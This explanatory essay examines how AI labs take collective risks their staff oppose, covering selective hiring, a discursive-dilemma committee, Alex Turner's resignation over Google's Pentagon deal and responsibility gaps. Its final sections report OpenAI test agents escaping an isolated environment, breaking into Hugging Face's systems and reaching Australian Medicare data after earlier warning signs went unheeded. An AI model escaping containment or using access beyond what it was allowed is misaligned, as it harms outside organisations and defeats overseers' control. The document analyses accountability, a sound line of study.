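Even an imperfect filter can leave a company whose employees, on average, underestimate the risk. Out of 400 applicants, 100 put the risk below 5%. Suppose they all join, along with one in ten of the other 300, whose average estimate is 12.5%. The company then has 130 employees with an average estimate of about 4.8%, still less than half the true figure. If the 30 worried employees later become unhappy and leave, the average falls back to 2.5%.

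The numbers are the same whether the company rejects worried applicants or worried people decline to apply. The difference matters for blame, because the company chooses its hiring policy but does not control who stays away. VojtaKovarik adds that a company might select for people who are too shy to speak up, or whose circumstances make them compliant. An employee whose visa depends on the job would be an example. Such people could estimate the risk correctly and still not object.

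However, selective hiring alone cannot explain Option A. A 2.5% chance of destroying the world still means 200 million expected deaths, and Option A has no benefit to offset them. Employees who accept such a risk must also believe that something outweighs it, unless they estimate the risk to be close to zero.

### Dismissing dissenters

Suppose every employee knows the true risk and opposes Option A. The company says it will dismiss anyone who refuses to work on it, or move them to a less relevant post. An employee who refuses will lose her influence, someone more willing will take her place, and the company will go ahead anyway.

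Refusing to work on a launch stops it only if enough people refuse. Suppose a launch needs ten engineers and the company can replace up to three of them in time. If three or fewer refuse, they lose their jobs and the launch goes ahead, while four refusals stop it. An engineer who cares only about the result has no reason to refuse if she expects fewer than three colleagues to do so. All ten may therefore work on a launch they all oppose. An agreement among them would solve the problem only if the company couldn't hire outsiders to replace them, which is why VojtaKovarik includes potential hires among the people who would have to coordinate.

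Diffusion of responsibility also leaves everyone inactive, but bystanders fail to act because someone else could help, whereas the engineer believes she can achieve nothing alone.

VojtaKovarik does not think her belief is entirely correct. Replacing someone takes time, and the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired that person already. Even one person's refusal therefore sets the company back somewhat, and he advises people not to comply with things they oppose.

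Some lab employees have tried to coordinate in public. Fortune (2026) reported in September that employees were dissenting openly and asking former colleagues to consider whether to keep working on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Such an appeal helps employees coordinate because those still inside learn that others share their doubts. But resigning also hurts the cause, since an engineer who has left can no longer be one of the four who refuse.

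### Compartmentalised information

Employees cannot object to a danger they do not know about. In VojtaKovarik's example, a person can recognise a risk only by knowing three facts, but a different team works on each one and the teams rarely talk.

A lab's testing team might know that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The staff who write the case for release might know that the case rests almost entirely on those tests. The product team might know that the next version will act without a person approving each step. Together, these facts suggest that the company is about to give a model more freedom based on evidence that may not apply outside testing. But each team knows only one of these facts and may consider it someone else's responsibility.

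A company could keep such a risk hidden by dismissing anyone who put the facts together, though VojtaKovarik thinks they might leave on their own. The risk could stay hidden even if a dedicated team understood it, as long as the team was isolated and its members left before they made friends elsewhere in the company. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the company underfunded the team by accident or let a culture develop in which its members preferred to leave.

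Scattered knowledge is a problem for courts as well as staff, because many legal claims depend on scienter, which means that the wrongdoer knew what they were doing or intended it. Hill and Shapira (2025), in *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture*, recommend that judges develop tools to infer scienter in large organisations. Without such tools, a company that spread its knowledge thinly enough could benefit because no individual knew. Thompson's argument about common patterns of fault also applies here, since a manager who knows that teams rarely talk to each other has some duty to ask what the other teams have found.

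VojtaKovarik adds that a company can set up its decision processes to favour certain views, promote people who hold them, or fund safety work in proportion to how much it helps the business. Employees may also sort themselves into teams by belief, so that those who disagree seldom meet.

### A committee that votes for what its members oppose

A company can act against its employees' judgement even when they are unbiased, well informed and free to speak. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) analyse how this can happen when a group has to answer several connected questions, a problem they call the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges disagree about which condition fails.

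The same pattern can arise in a lab where three reviewers must decide whether to release a model. The company's rule allows release only if the tests were valid and the safeguards work.

| | Were the tests valid? | Do the safeguards work? | Should the company release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

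Each reviewer's answers are consistent with the rule. If the committee votes directly on release, it rejects the model by two to one. If it votes on each condition and applies the rule to the results, it approves the model, because each condition has two votes in favour. List and Pettit call the first procedure conclusion-driven and the second premise-driven.

With three conditions, the company can release a model that every reviewer opposes. Suppose the company must also have secured the model against theft. Reviewer 1 doubts only the safeguards, Reviewer 2 doubts only the tests, and Reviewer 3 now doubts only the security. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, although all three reviewers believe the company should not release the model.

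An investigator who questioned these reviewers might find nothing to blame them for, because they answered honestly and none of them wanted the outcome. Whoever chose the voting procedure would have more to explain, but that person may have left years ago, or the company may have just fallen into the habit of having one team approve the tests and another approve the safeguards.

The premise-driven procedure does not always favour risk. In one of List and Pettit's examples, the three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and so opposes the purchase, but every condition has majority support, so they buy the guard if they vote on the conditions separately. Voting this way makes it easier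 to reach whichever outcome requires all the conditions to be met. A lab that released a model unless reviewers found a fault both serious and likely would therefore be more cautious if the reviewers voted separately on seriousness and likelihood.

Nor can the lab escape the problem by finding a cleverer way of counting votes. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

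- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every member's views the same weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the group's answer depends only on who supports that proposition.
- The group's resulting judgements are complete, consistent and include whatever follows logically from them.

The proof for the three reviewers in the table uses *P* for "the tests were valid" and *Q* for "the safeguards work". Two reviewers accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept "not both *P* and *Q*". Since the procedure treats all members alike and all propositions alike, the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both *P* and *Q*", which implies *P*, a statement it has rejected.

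Groups therefore have to give something up. They can discuss until their views converge, but that may not happen. They can give some propositions priority, as the premise-driven procedure does, but members may disagree about which ones. They can require a larger majority. List and Pettit show that consistency across three connected propositions requires more than two-thirds of the votes, which means unanimity in a committee of three. The reviewers in the table would then affirm neither condition and could not decide about release. This deadlock is safe if the laboratory holds the model until the committee agrees, but not if it releases the model by default.

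Or the group can give one person the authority to decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to this, since the chief executive or a designate decides on releases, although the board can reverse the decision. This makes one person answerable, but the problem remains if the chief executive's information comes from a committee that has decided each condition separately. A summary saying that the reviewers approved both the tests and the safeguards would be accurate but would conceal that most of them opposed release.

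List and Pettit assume that people answer yes or no, without degrees of confidence. Real committees can talk before they vote. No public evidence shows that a lab's reviewers have ever split in this way, though outsiders would probably not know if they had.

### An employee's reply

In the comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a commenter who describes working at OpenAI supports some of the mechanisms and doubts others. VojtaKovarik thanks the commenter by the username leogao.

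According to leogao, selective hiring is "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many of those who care a lot become stressed and leave. The great majority of staff do not treat extinction as a serious possibility, and perhaps most do not really take seriously the prospect of AI as capable as people. Some defend their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and that another company would do it if OpenAI stopped.

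Compartmentalisation, by contrast, is probably not a large factor, "at least not yet". Teams in a big company don't talk to each other unless someone works hard to make them, but leogao doubts that sharing more information would make many people worry about extinction. If that is right, the staff disagree more about what the facts imply than about the facts themselves.

Being fired for caring about extinction also appears to be rare. According to leogao, only Leopold Aschenbrenner could arguably count as fired for acting on such beliefs, and the circumstances were complicated. Others had acted on their beliefs to a similar extent and kept their jobs. Most worried employees who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

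This weakens the idea that employees keep quiet for fear of dismissal, but dismissals would also be rare if the threat worked so well that hardly anyone tested it. VojtaKovarik raised this possibility and conceded that it would be hard to investigate. Being sidelined can also have a similar effect to dismissal, since an employee who loses her influence can no longer do much about Option A.

The reply suggests that a gentler pressure matters more. Like almost any business, OpenAI rewards work that is obviously useful to the company with promotions and resources. Alignment research gets a large boost if it improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in an existing product. In leogao's view, this probably explains why so much research uses the vocabulary of alignment but studies the current model, when the original concern was with far more capable ones. A researcher can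 follow these incentives for years without anyone telling her to ignore a danger.

Another commenter was astonished that the heads of labs publicly warn of extinction while most of their staff do not take the warning seriously, and wondered whether discussing it was taboo. leogao replied that most people at any company see their job as just a job. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and newcomers from Google and Amazon brought those companies' habits with them. Another commenter objected that indifference had not been normal in OpenAI's early days. If worried people decline to join, and those already there feel sidelined and leave, the company has in effect filtered them out, even without a policy of doing so.

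These comments are one employee's impressions of one company, and leogao presented them as guesses. Someone who has stayed at OpenAI may also have had a better experience than those who left. But the comments do not read as a defence of the company, and leogao agrees with VojtaKovarik on selective hiring, the subject on which an insider would have the best chance of noticing a mistake.

### Why each lab can seem the responsible one

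One commenter proposed a mechanism that VojtaKovarik had left out. Many employees believe that their company reduces the danger by succeeding. They think a leading lab can use its influence to argue for good policies. It can also take cheap safety and security measures that a less careful company would skip, showing everyone how cheap they are. If the lab went bankrupt, they believe, its power would pass to someone worse.

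This changes the choice employees believe they face. VojtaKovarik stipulated that Option A has no benefit. But suppose an employee thinks that losing 20% of market share would hand the lead to a rival with a 15% chance of destroying the world. She can accept that Option A carries a 10% risk and still sincerely consider it the safer option. The company does not need to mislead or threaten her, because she wants it to choose the option that is better for it financially.

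The commenter was unsure how often this reasoning is wrong, but found it worrying that so many people at so many labs believe it. They cannot all be right if each lab would lose its lead to another of these labs. For example, if Lab X would lose its lead to Lab Y, and Lab Y to Lab X, their employees cannot both be working for the more careful company. Both groups could be right if a reckless third company would take over from either lab. To test her belief, an employee therefore has to ask which company would gain from her lab's restraint and how it would behave.

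The belief is also convenient because it gives employees a reason to stay in well-paid, interesting work and can justify almost any decision that keeps the company ahead. A promise to slow down is valuable because it shows that the lab is responsible, but breaking the promise can seem responsible too if a rival is catching up. The moral argument about individuals is partly about whether employees who find such a belief convenient are at fault for not examining it, while the structural argument about competition is partly about whether rivalry makes the belief true.

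An employee can support a slowdown across all labs while working at one that keeps racing, because he may believe that his own company should not slow down alone. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered it risky to race towards models that would build improved versions of themselves. He favoured voluntary slowdowns by the labs, along with binding rules that might require all of them to move at a more considered pace.

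### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms can produce the same public result, where a lab takes a risk and few employees object. Evidence from inside the company could distinguish between the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Evidence that it is at work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | Board records show directors rejecting a safer option because of what they owe shareholders | Directors with a legal duty to put safety first make the same choices |
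| Selective hiring | New recruits estimate the risk well below equally qualified people who declined to join or whom the company rejected | The two groups give similar estimates |
| Departure of worried staff | Employees with high estimates leave sooner than their colleagues | Both groups leave at the same rate |
| Fear of dismissal or demotion | Many staff privately oppose a decision and say they would object if enough colleagues did | Staff who object keep their posts and influence, and their colleagues know it |
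| Compartmentalised information | Employees become more worried when they see every team's findings together | Their views hardly change |
| Discursive dilemma | Votes show a majority for every condition and a majority against release | A majority supports both the conditions and release |
| Belief that the company's success lowers the risk | Support for a risky decision falls if staff learn that an equally careful lab would otherwise take the lead | Support stays the same |

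An anonymous survey could test several of these explanations at once by asking the same people for their estimates of the risk when they applied, when they joined, two years later and when they left. A low average on the first day would point to hiring. If the average later fell but individuals' estimates did not, the likely cause would be worried people leaving. If employees lowered their estimates while they worked at the company, they might have learned something reassuring or absorbed their colleagues' beliefs. To tell which, researchers would need to know what evidence had changed their minds.

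One commenter listed questions for people who have worked at labs. Do interviewers ask about catastrophic risk, and do they favour agreeable or outspoken candidates? How often do employees disagree with the company's direction without telling anyone, and why? Of those who do speak up, how many are still on the same team two years later? Do members of risk teams find themselves softening their assessments when they write to people elsewhere in the company? The last question matters because softening could hide a danger even if every team talked to every other.

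VojtaKovarik welcomed the questions but warned that a company can select for a belief without anyone mentioning it. Interviewers might reject worried applicants for poor "culture fit", or favour a trait that happens to go with low estimates of risk. He compared this with discrimination against women in hiring and pay, which can also exist without an explicit policy. Investigators can just as easily believe in a mechanism that doesn't exist, because when they find no sign of it they can always suppose that it works more indirectly. He had no solution, but suggested collecting past cases in which standard methods missed real wrongdoing, and cases in which people kept looking until they found signs of wrongdoing that had never happened.

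## Google's Pentagon contract and Alex Turner's resignation

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these mechanisms shaped a particular decision, because the people involved rarely describe it in public. Google's contract to supply AI to the US military for classified work is an exception. The press reported the deal on 27 April 2026. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent it, and he left the company on 9 June. In July he published *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), which names the people he had asked for help and describes what each of them did.

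Turner does not quote private remarks without permission. He warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. Press reports and public statements support much of the rest of his account, but some of the most important exchanges were private.

### The promises and the pressure

Google had promised more than once to keep its AI out of weapons. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, said the agreement to sell the company to Google in 2014 ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.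 The signatories objected, among other things, to machines taking lives when nobody would be culpable. Google's AI principles of that year excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but the company removed both exclusions in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's military contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in late February the Pentagon gave the company a few days to drop those limits or be labeled a supply chain risk, which would force other military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label, and the company sued.

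Turner had two objections to "all lawful use". Surveillance laws predate AI systems that can profile a whole population, so they permit a great deal of surveillance. The Pentagon had also insisted that some strikes were legal when independent experts considered them possible war crimes.

### What Turner tried

Turner's campaign began with a different issue. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department. He doubted that a petition would stop the sales or that Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but he thought the company depended on a few stars who would be hard to replace. So he looked for someone whose threat to leave would worry Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He settled on Dean, the chief scientist, who co-led work on the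 Gemini models and had publicly condemned the killing of Pretti.

Relying on one person avoided the coordination problem that keeps ten reluctant engineers at work. Turner expected a larger group to break up if Pichai offered its senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, nobody would know who was still prepared to leave.

Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March.

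When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded to be "a unified voice" for the field. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement and hold a vote. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and announced that IASEAI was "likely" to poll its members on whether to defend Anthropic's right to refuse. In a show of hands, the audience almost unanimously supported a statement.

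The poll never took place and IASEAI issued no statement. Its interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, told Turner that the association needed more time, did not know which principle to cite, saw "pros and cons" in joining the news cycle and wanted to improve its procedures. His last reason was that Anthropic had by then made its own statement. Russell had promised less than Turner's summary suggests, since he said on stage that they would try to hold the poll "if we have time". But Google did not sign for another two months, during which Turner kept asking for help, including private introductions to Google's decision-makers.

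Turner posted a call in a DeepMind discussion channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He contacted them privately about a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

In March Dean also signed an amicus brief, a court submission by outsiders to a case, supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited him and seven of the other 17 signatories from DeepMind. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief added to some officials' worry that Google might accept a contract and later back out. Turner urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company too, but they did not, though Microsoft filed one.

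Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not accept "all lawful use". He sent them a memo predicting that it would, but they were not persuaded. He cited Google's government contracts, its exposure to antitrust action and its record of complying with the authorities when less was at stake.

For his lunch with Dean on 17 March, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to demand from Pichai. It set two limits on government use of Google's AI:

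- A system could not select and attack human targets without appropriate human control over each attack. A neutral auditor would check compliance, and defences against incoming munitions would remain permissible.
- The government could not use the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of an investigation.

If an agency insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda justifying the intended uses. The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google Cloud, to advise on contracts. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would record any override. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches.

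Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the suggestion. Turner says nothing else about their lunch. On 1 April, Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Turner asked the two senior staff to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again, but got no reply.

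Just before the deal, Turner joined more than 600 employees in signing a letter that asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signatories, who included directors and vice presidents, argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google would not be associated with serious harm, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner would have chosen a different limit, but he thought this one was better than none. Late at night, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed the deal.

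The table sets out what Turner reports about those he approached, along with reasons they gave in public.

| Approached | Power | Earlier commitment | What they did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Could refuse the contract | None that Turner cites | Did not answer the email; Turner names him as the person who signed the deal | None to Turner |
| Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud | Ran the business that sells cloud services | None that Turner cites | Did not answer the email | None |
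| Jeff Dean, chief scientist | Could threaten to leave and damage the Gemini project | 2018 pledge | Signed the brief for Anthropic; did not take up the review body; stayed until August | Turner withholds what Dean told him |
| Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind | Could press Pichai and order an evaluation | 2014 condition of sale; 2018 pledge | Referred the proposal to policy staff | In an interview about military work, that the world had become more dangerous and Google needed to work with governments |
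| Two senior policy staff | Could recommend the proposal to Hassabis | One asked Turner for updates | Never sent him an evaluation | None |
| Google's legal department | Could seek to file a brief for the company | None that Turner cites | Filed nothing | None that Turner reports |
| Stuart Russell, IASEAI | Could speak with authority on autonomous weapons and contact people at Google | Announced a likely poll; by Turner's account, agreed to seek a statement | Made no statement | None directly; Nitzberg explained IASEAI's silence |
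| IASEAI, through Mark Nitzberg | Could poll its members and publish the result | Told the audience that it would ask members' opinions | Held no poll and made no statement | Lack of time, uncertainty about the principle, and the others Nitzberg listed |
| Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited living computer scientist | Had the respect of many DeepMind staff | Signed a 2025 call for international red lines on AI | His office declined to make a statement | None |

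### A guarantee or a seat at the table

Hassabis told his biographer that in negotiations with Google he had sought "trustless" safety protections, meaning ones that would not depend on trusting the company. He also tried to move DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused.

Hassabis came to think such structures would not work anyway. In his view, a governance board would probably do the wrong thing in a crisis, and a charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" and could help make decisions when a safety issue arose.

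Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same crisis as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, because an executive owns shares, has friends among his colleagues and sees himself as part of the company. He adds that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after losing the argument for a separate structure. The military contract then tested that philosophy. Hassabis was at the table, but in Turner's view the company made no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns.

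Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, so the outcome doesn't show how much difference his seat made. In February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. Turner accepts that the company can sometimes stop a project with an obvious military purpose. But its reviewers can't weigh the benefits and harms of a contract that permits any lawful use if they don't know what the military will do with the model.

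Turner's proposal would not have removed the need for trust either. It depended on a chief scientist who would choose good reviewers, and Dean left Google less than five months after Turner offered him that role. But overruling the reviewers would at least have left a record. Google's 2018 principles lacked even that protection, since the company could delete its own exclusions and employees could only complain. According to IBTimes UK, the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori told Bloomberg that when staff raised concerns about the Pentagon deal, the company encouraged them to trust its leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

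### Google's side

According to press reports that Turner quotes, Google and the government agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Turner nevertheless describes the deal as having no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance. He considers "should not" non-binding and the terms weaker than those OpenAI accepted. Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* notes that the contract gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The contract also requires Google to help adjust safety filters at the government's request. On these reported terms, Google has little means of enforcing the agreed limits.

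In May a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. The subordinates who liked his proposal may have been receptive, but the reported contract contains none of the proposal's binding terms.

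Managers reassured staff that the military would only get access to Google's commercial models through an interface, under standard industry terms. Turner considers this misleading. A provider can ordinarily see the requests customers send through such an interface, but he guesses that for classified work the models run on isolated military servers that send nothing back to Google.

Hassabis defended the wider policy in an interview after the 2025 change, arguing that nobody could assume democratic values would win and that companies needed to work with governments. He maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks. Turner answers that a principle is supposed to bind people in advance, so that they can't later talk themselves out of it, and that a rule to weigh each case on its merits doesn't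 do this. He adds that Google could support democratic governments and still refuse particular uses.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms comparable to Google's, and that only Anthropic had refused. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He wanted Google to be willing to turn down the contract, and he hoped that an earlier show of independence might have brought OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition. In 2018, Google's staff forced it to give up a military contract after about 4,000 of them signed a petition and several resigned. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had since lost much of that leverage.

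Dean left in August 2026, several weeks after Turner's essay appeared, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. In his announcement, quoted in *Who is Jeff Dean?* (2026), he said he was excited to try something new in a smaller setting. Turner added a note praising Dean for honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon deal. Google invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). In the same reorganisation, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became its chairman.

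Dean's departure is ambiguous evidence about his leverage. He recalled that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him and his co-founders, which suggests that Pichai would have taken a threat to resign in March seriously. But Pichai let them go and backed their company, so he might also have accepted Dean's resignation and signed the contract. Turner infers that Dean never made the threat, because he would expect it to have led to some binding terms in the contract. That does not follow if Pichai would have refused to change the contract despite the threat.

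### Many hands, or known people who declined to act?

Pichai had the authority to refuse this contract, and Turner could list the few people at Google who might have changed Pichai's mind, so the problem of many hands explains little about who could have stopped the contract. Dean and Hassabis both took some action, but less than Turner wanted.

So many people handled the proposal that it is hard to tell what happened to it. It passed from Hassabis to two policy staff and then to their subordinates, and Turner still does not know why nobody evaluated it in time. An investigator could probably find out by interviewing fewer than ten people. Outsiders also don't know who negotiated the contract's wording or who advised Pichai to accept it.

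There is little evidence of diffusion of responsibility, in which people don't act because they assume someone else will. The closest example is Nitzberg's argument that IASEAI no longer needed to speak once Anthropic had. Turner suspects that many of the others feared the Trump administration, which is a different reason for not acting. Such fear may partly excuse someone, depending on what they stood to lose.

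The people Turner names also differ in how much responsibility they bear. Pichai controlled the decision, while Dean and Hassabis had influence over it and had made a personal promise. Russell and Bengio could only have added to the pressure on Google. IASEAI had little influence over the contract, but its failure is the easiest to establish, because it told a room full of people that it would consult its members and needed nobody's permission to do so. Bengio had made no such promise about this dispute, and signing a general call for red lines did not oblige him to join every campaign.

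Whether Dean and Hassabis broke their pledge depends on what counts as supporting autonomous weapons. A defender could argue that Google sold a general-purpose model under a contract that discourages such use. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Ignorance can be an excuse under Thompson's conditions for blame, but it is a weak one for executives who knowingly accept a contract under which they may never learn how the military uses their model.

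The signatories pledged to hold themselves to a high standard, but the pledge named no one to judge whether they met it, and they didn't have to explain themselves to anyone who could impose consequences for breaking it. Turner says that signatories still at Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, openly renounce it, or resign. He can make this demand publicly, but he can't compel them to answer.

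Turner criticises individuals by name, but he concludes that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. Blaming individuals is compatible with wanting structural change, because a structure that depends on unusual courage may be badly designed even if the people who lacked that courage deserve some blame. The companies were under real pressure, but Anthropic's refusal shows that they still had a choice.

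## Who answers when a lab's AI agents cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal with little human supervision, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Someone at Google had to sign the Pentagon contract, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If no human directed the break-in, it may seem that no human is responsible for it.

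### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee and did not control. This makes it hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. In his view, society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

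Krook applies this to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who instructs an agent can predict everything it will do. A court cannot convict the agent either, because the law does not treat it as a person with intentions. Krook adds that the problem of many hands also arises when several agents work together.

Whether there is a gap depends on how much foresight and control blame requires. Suppose a man lets a dog that bites off its lead in a park. He cannot foresee whom it will bite or control it once it is loose, but people still blame him for the injury because he knew it might bite someone and chose to release it. So a true gap requires that nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm and prevented it. If one employee saw the danger and another had the power to stop the test, the two could have talked, and their failure to do so is a problem of many hands.

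### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began with a test that OpenAI set up itself. The company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was evaluating several models with reduced safeguards, including one it kept for internal research. The agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng.

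Hugging Face discovered the attack. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

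In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. In August, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*. That explains in general terms what went wrong, but not who should have prevented it.

According to the same review, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, which weakens any claim that the attack was a complete surprise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. An employee who saw a sign and let the tests continue has to explain why, while one who never saw it can plead ignorance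 unless it was her job to look for it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but people can be negligent without malice. On 2 August he also called the event "very weird and unprecedented", in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This supports the idea of a gap, since people can hardly foresee something that has never happened. But he spoke more than three weeks before OpenAI published its account of the earlier signs.

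### The breach in Australia

On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing past incidents in light of that attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives these dates.

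OpenAI says that the breach happened while it was evaluating the model and that the model accessed no personal health records. The agent was researching public spending on medicine, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. (California's complaint speaks of foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", which makes the breach sound more serious than it does in the Australian reports.)

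OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He admitted that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's agents had accessed at least five Australian government websites. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

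His admission shows that even if every lab employee were willing to answer questions, a forum could not ask about a breach it didn't know about. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the Australian government depended on the company responsible for the breach to report it.

Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that staff had wanted to contact their technical counterparts because "people were thinking about this as a technical situation", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him. Both explanations are plausible, but neither involves a responsibility gap. An agent's behaviour may be hard to predict, but OpenAI employees knew about the breach in August and controlled when they sent the email. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since alerted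 the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

He did not publicly specify which "people" had treated the breach as a technical matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the final say over its models. He declined to appear at the hearing, so the parliament could question the company but not him.

OpenAI may not be solely responsible for the slow response. Australia's deputy prime minister met Altman about a week before the formal notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An investigator would need to separate the weeks when only OpenAI knew from the time after its email reached a public inbox.

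### When another company runs the test

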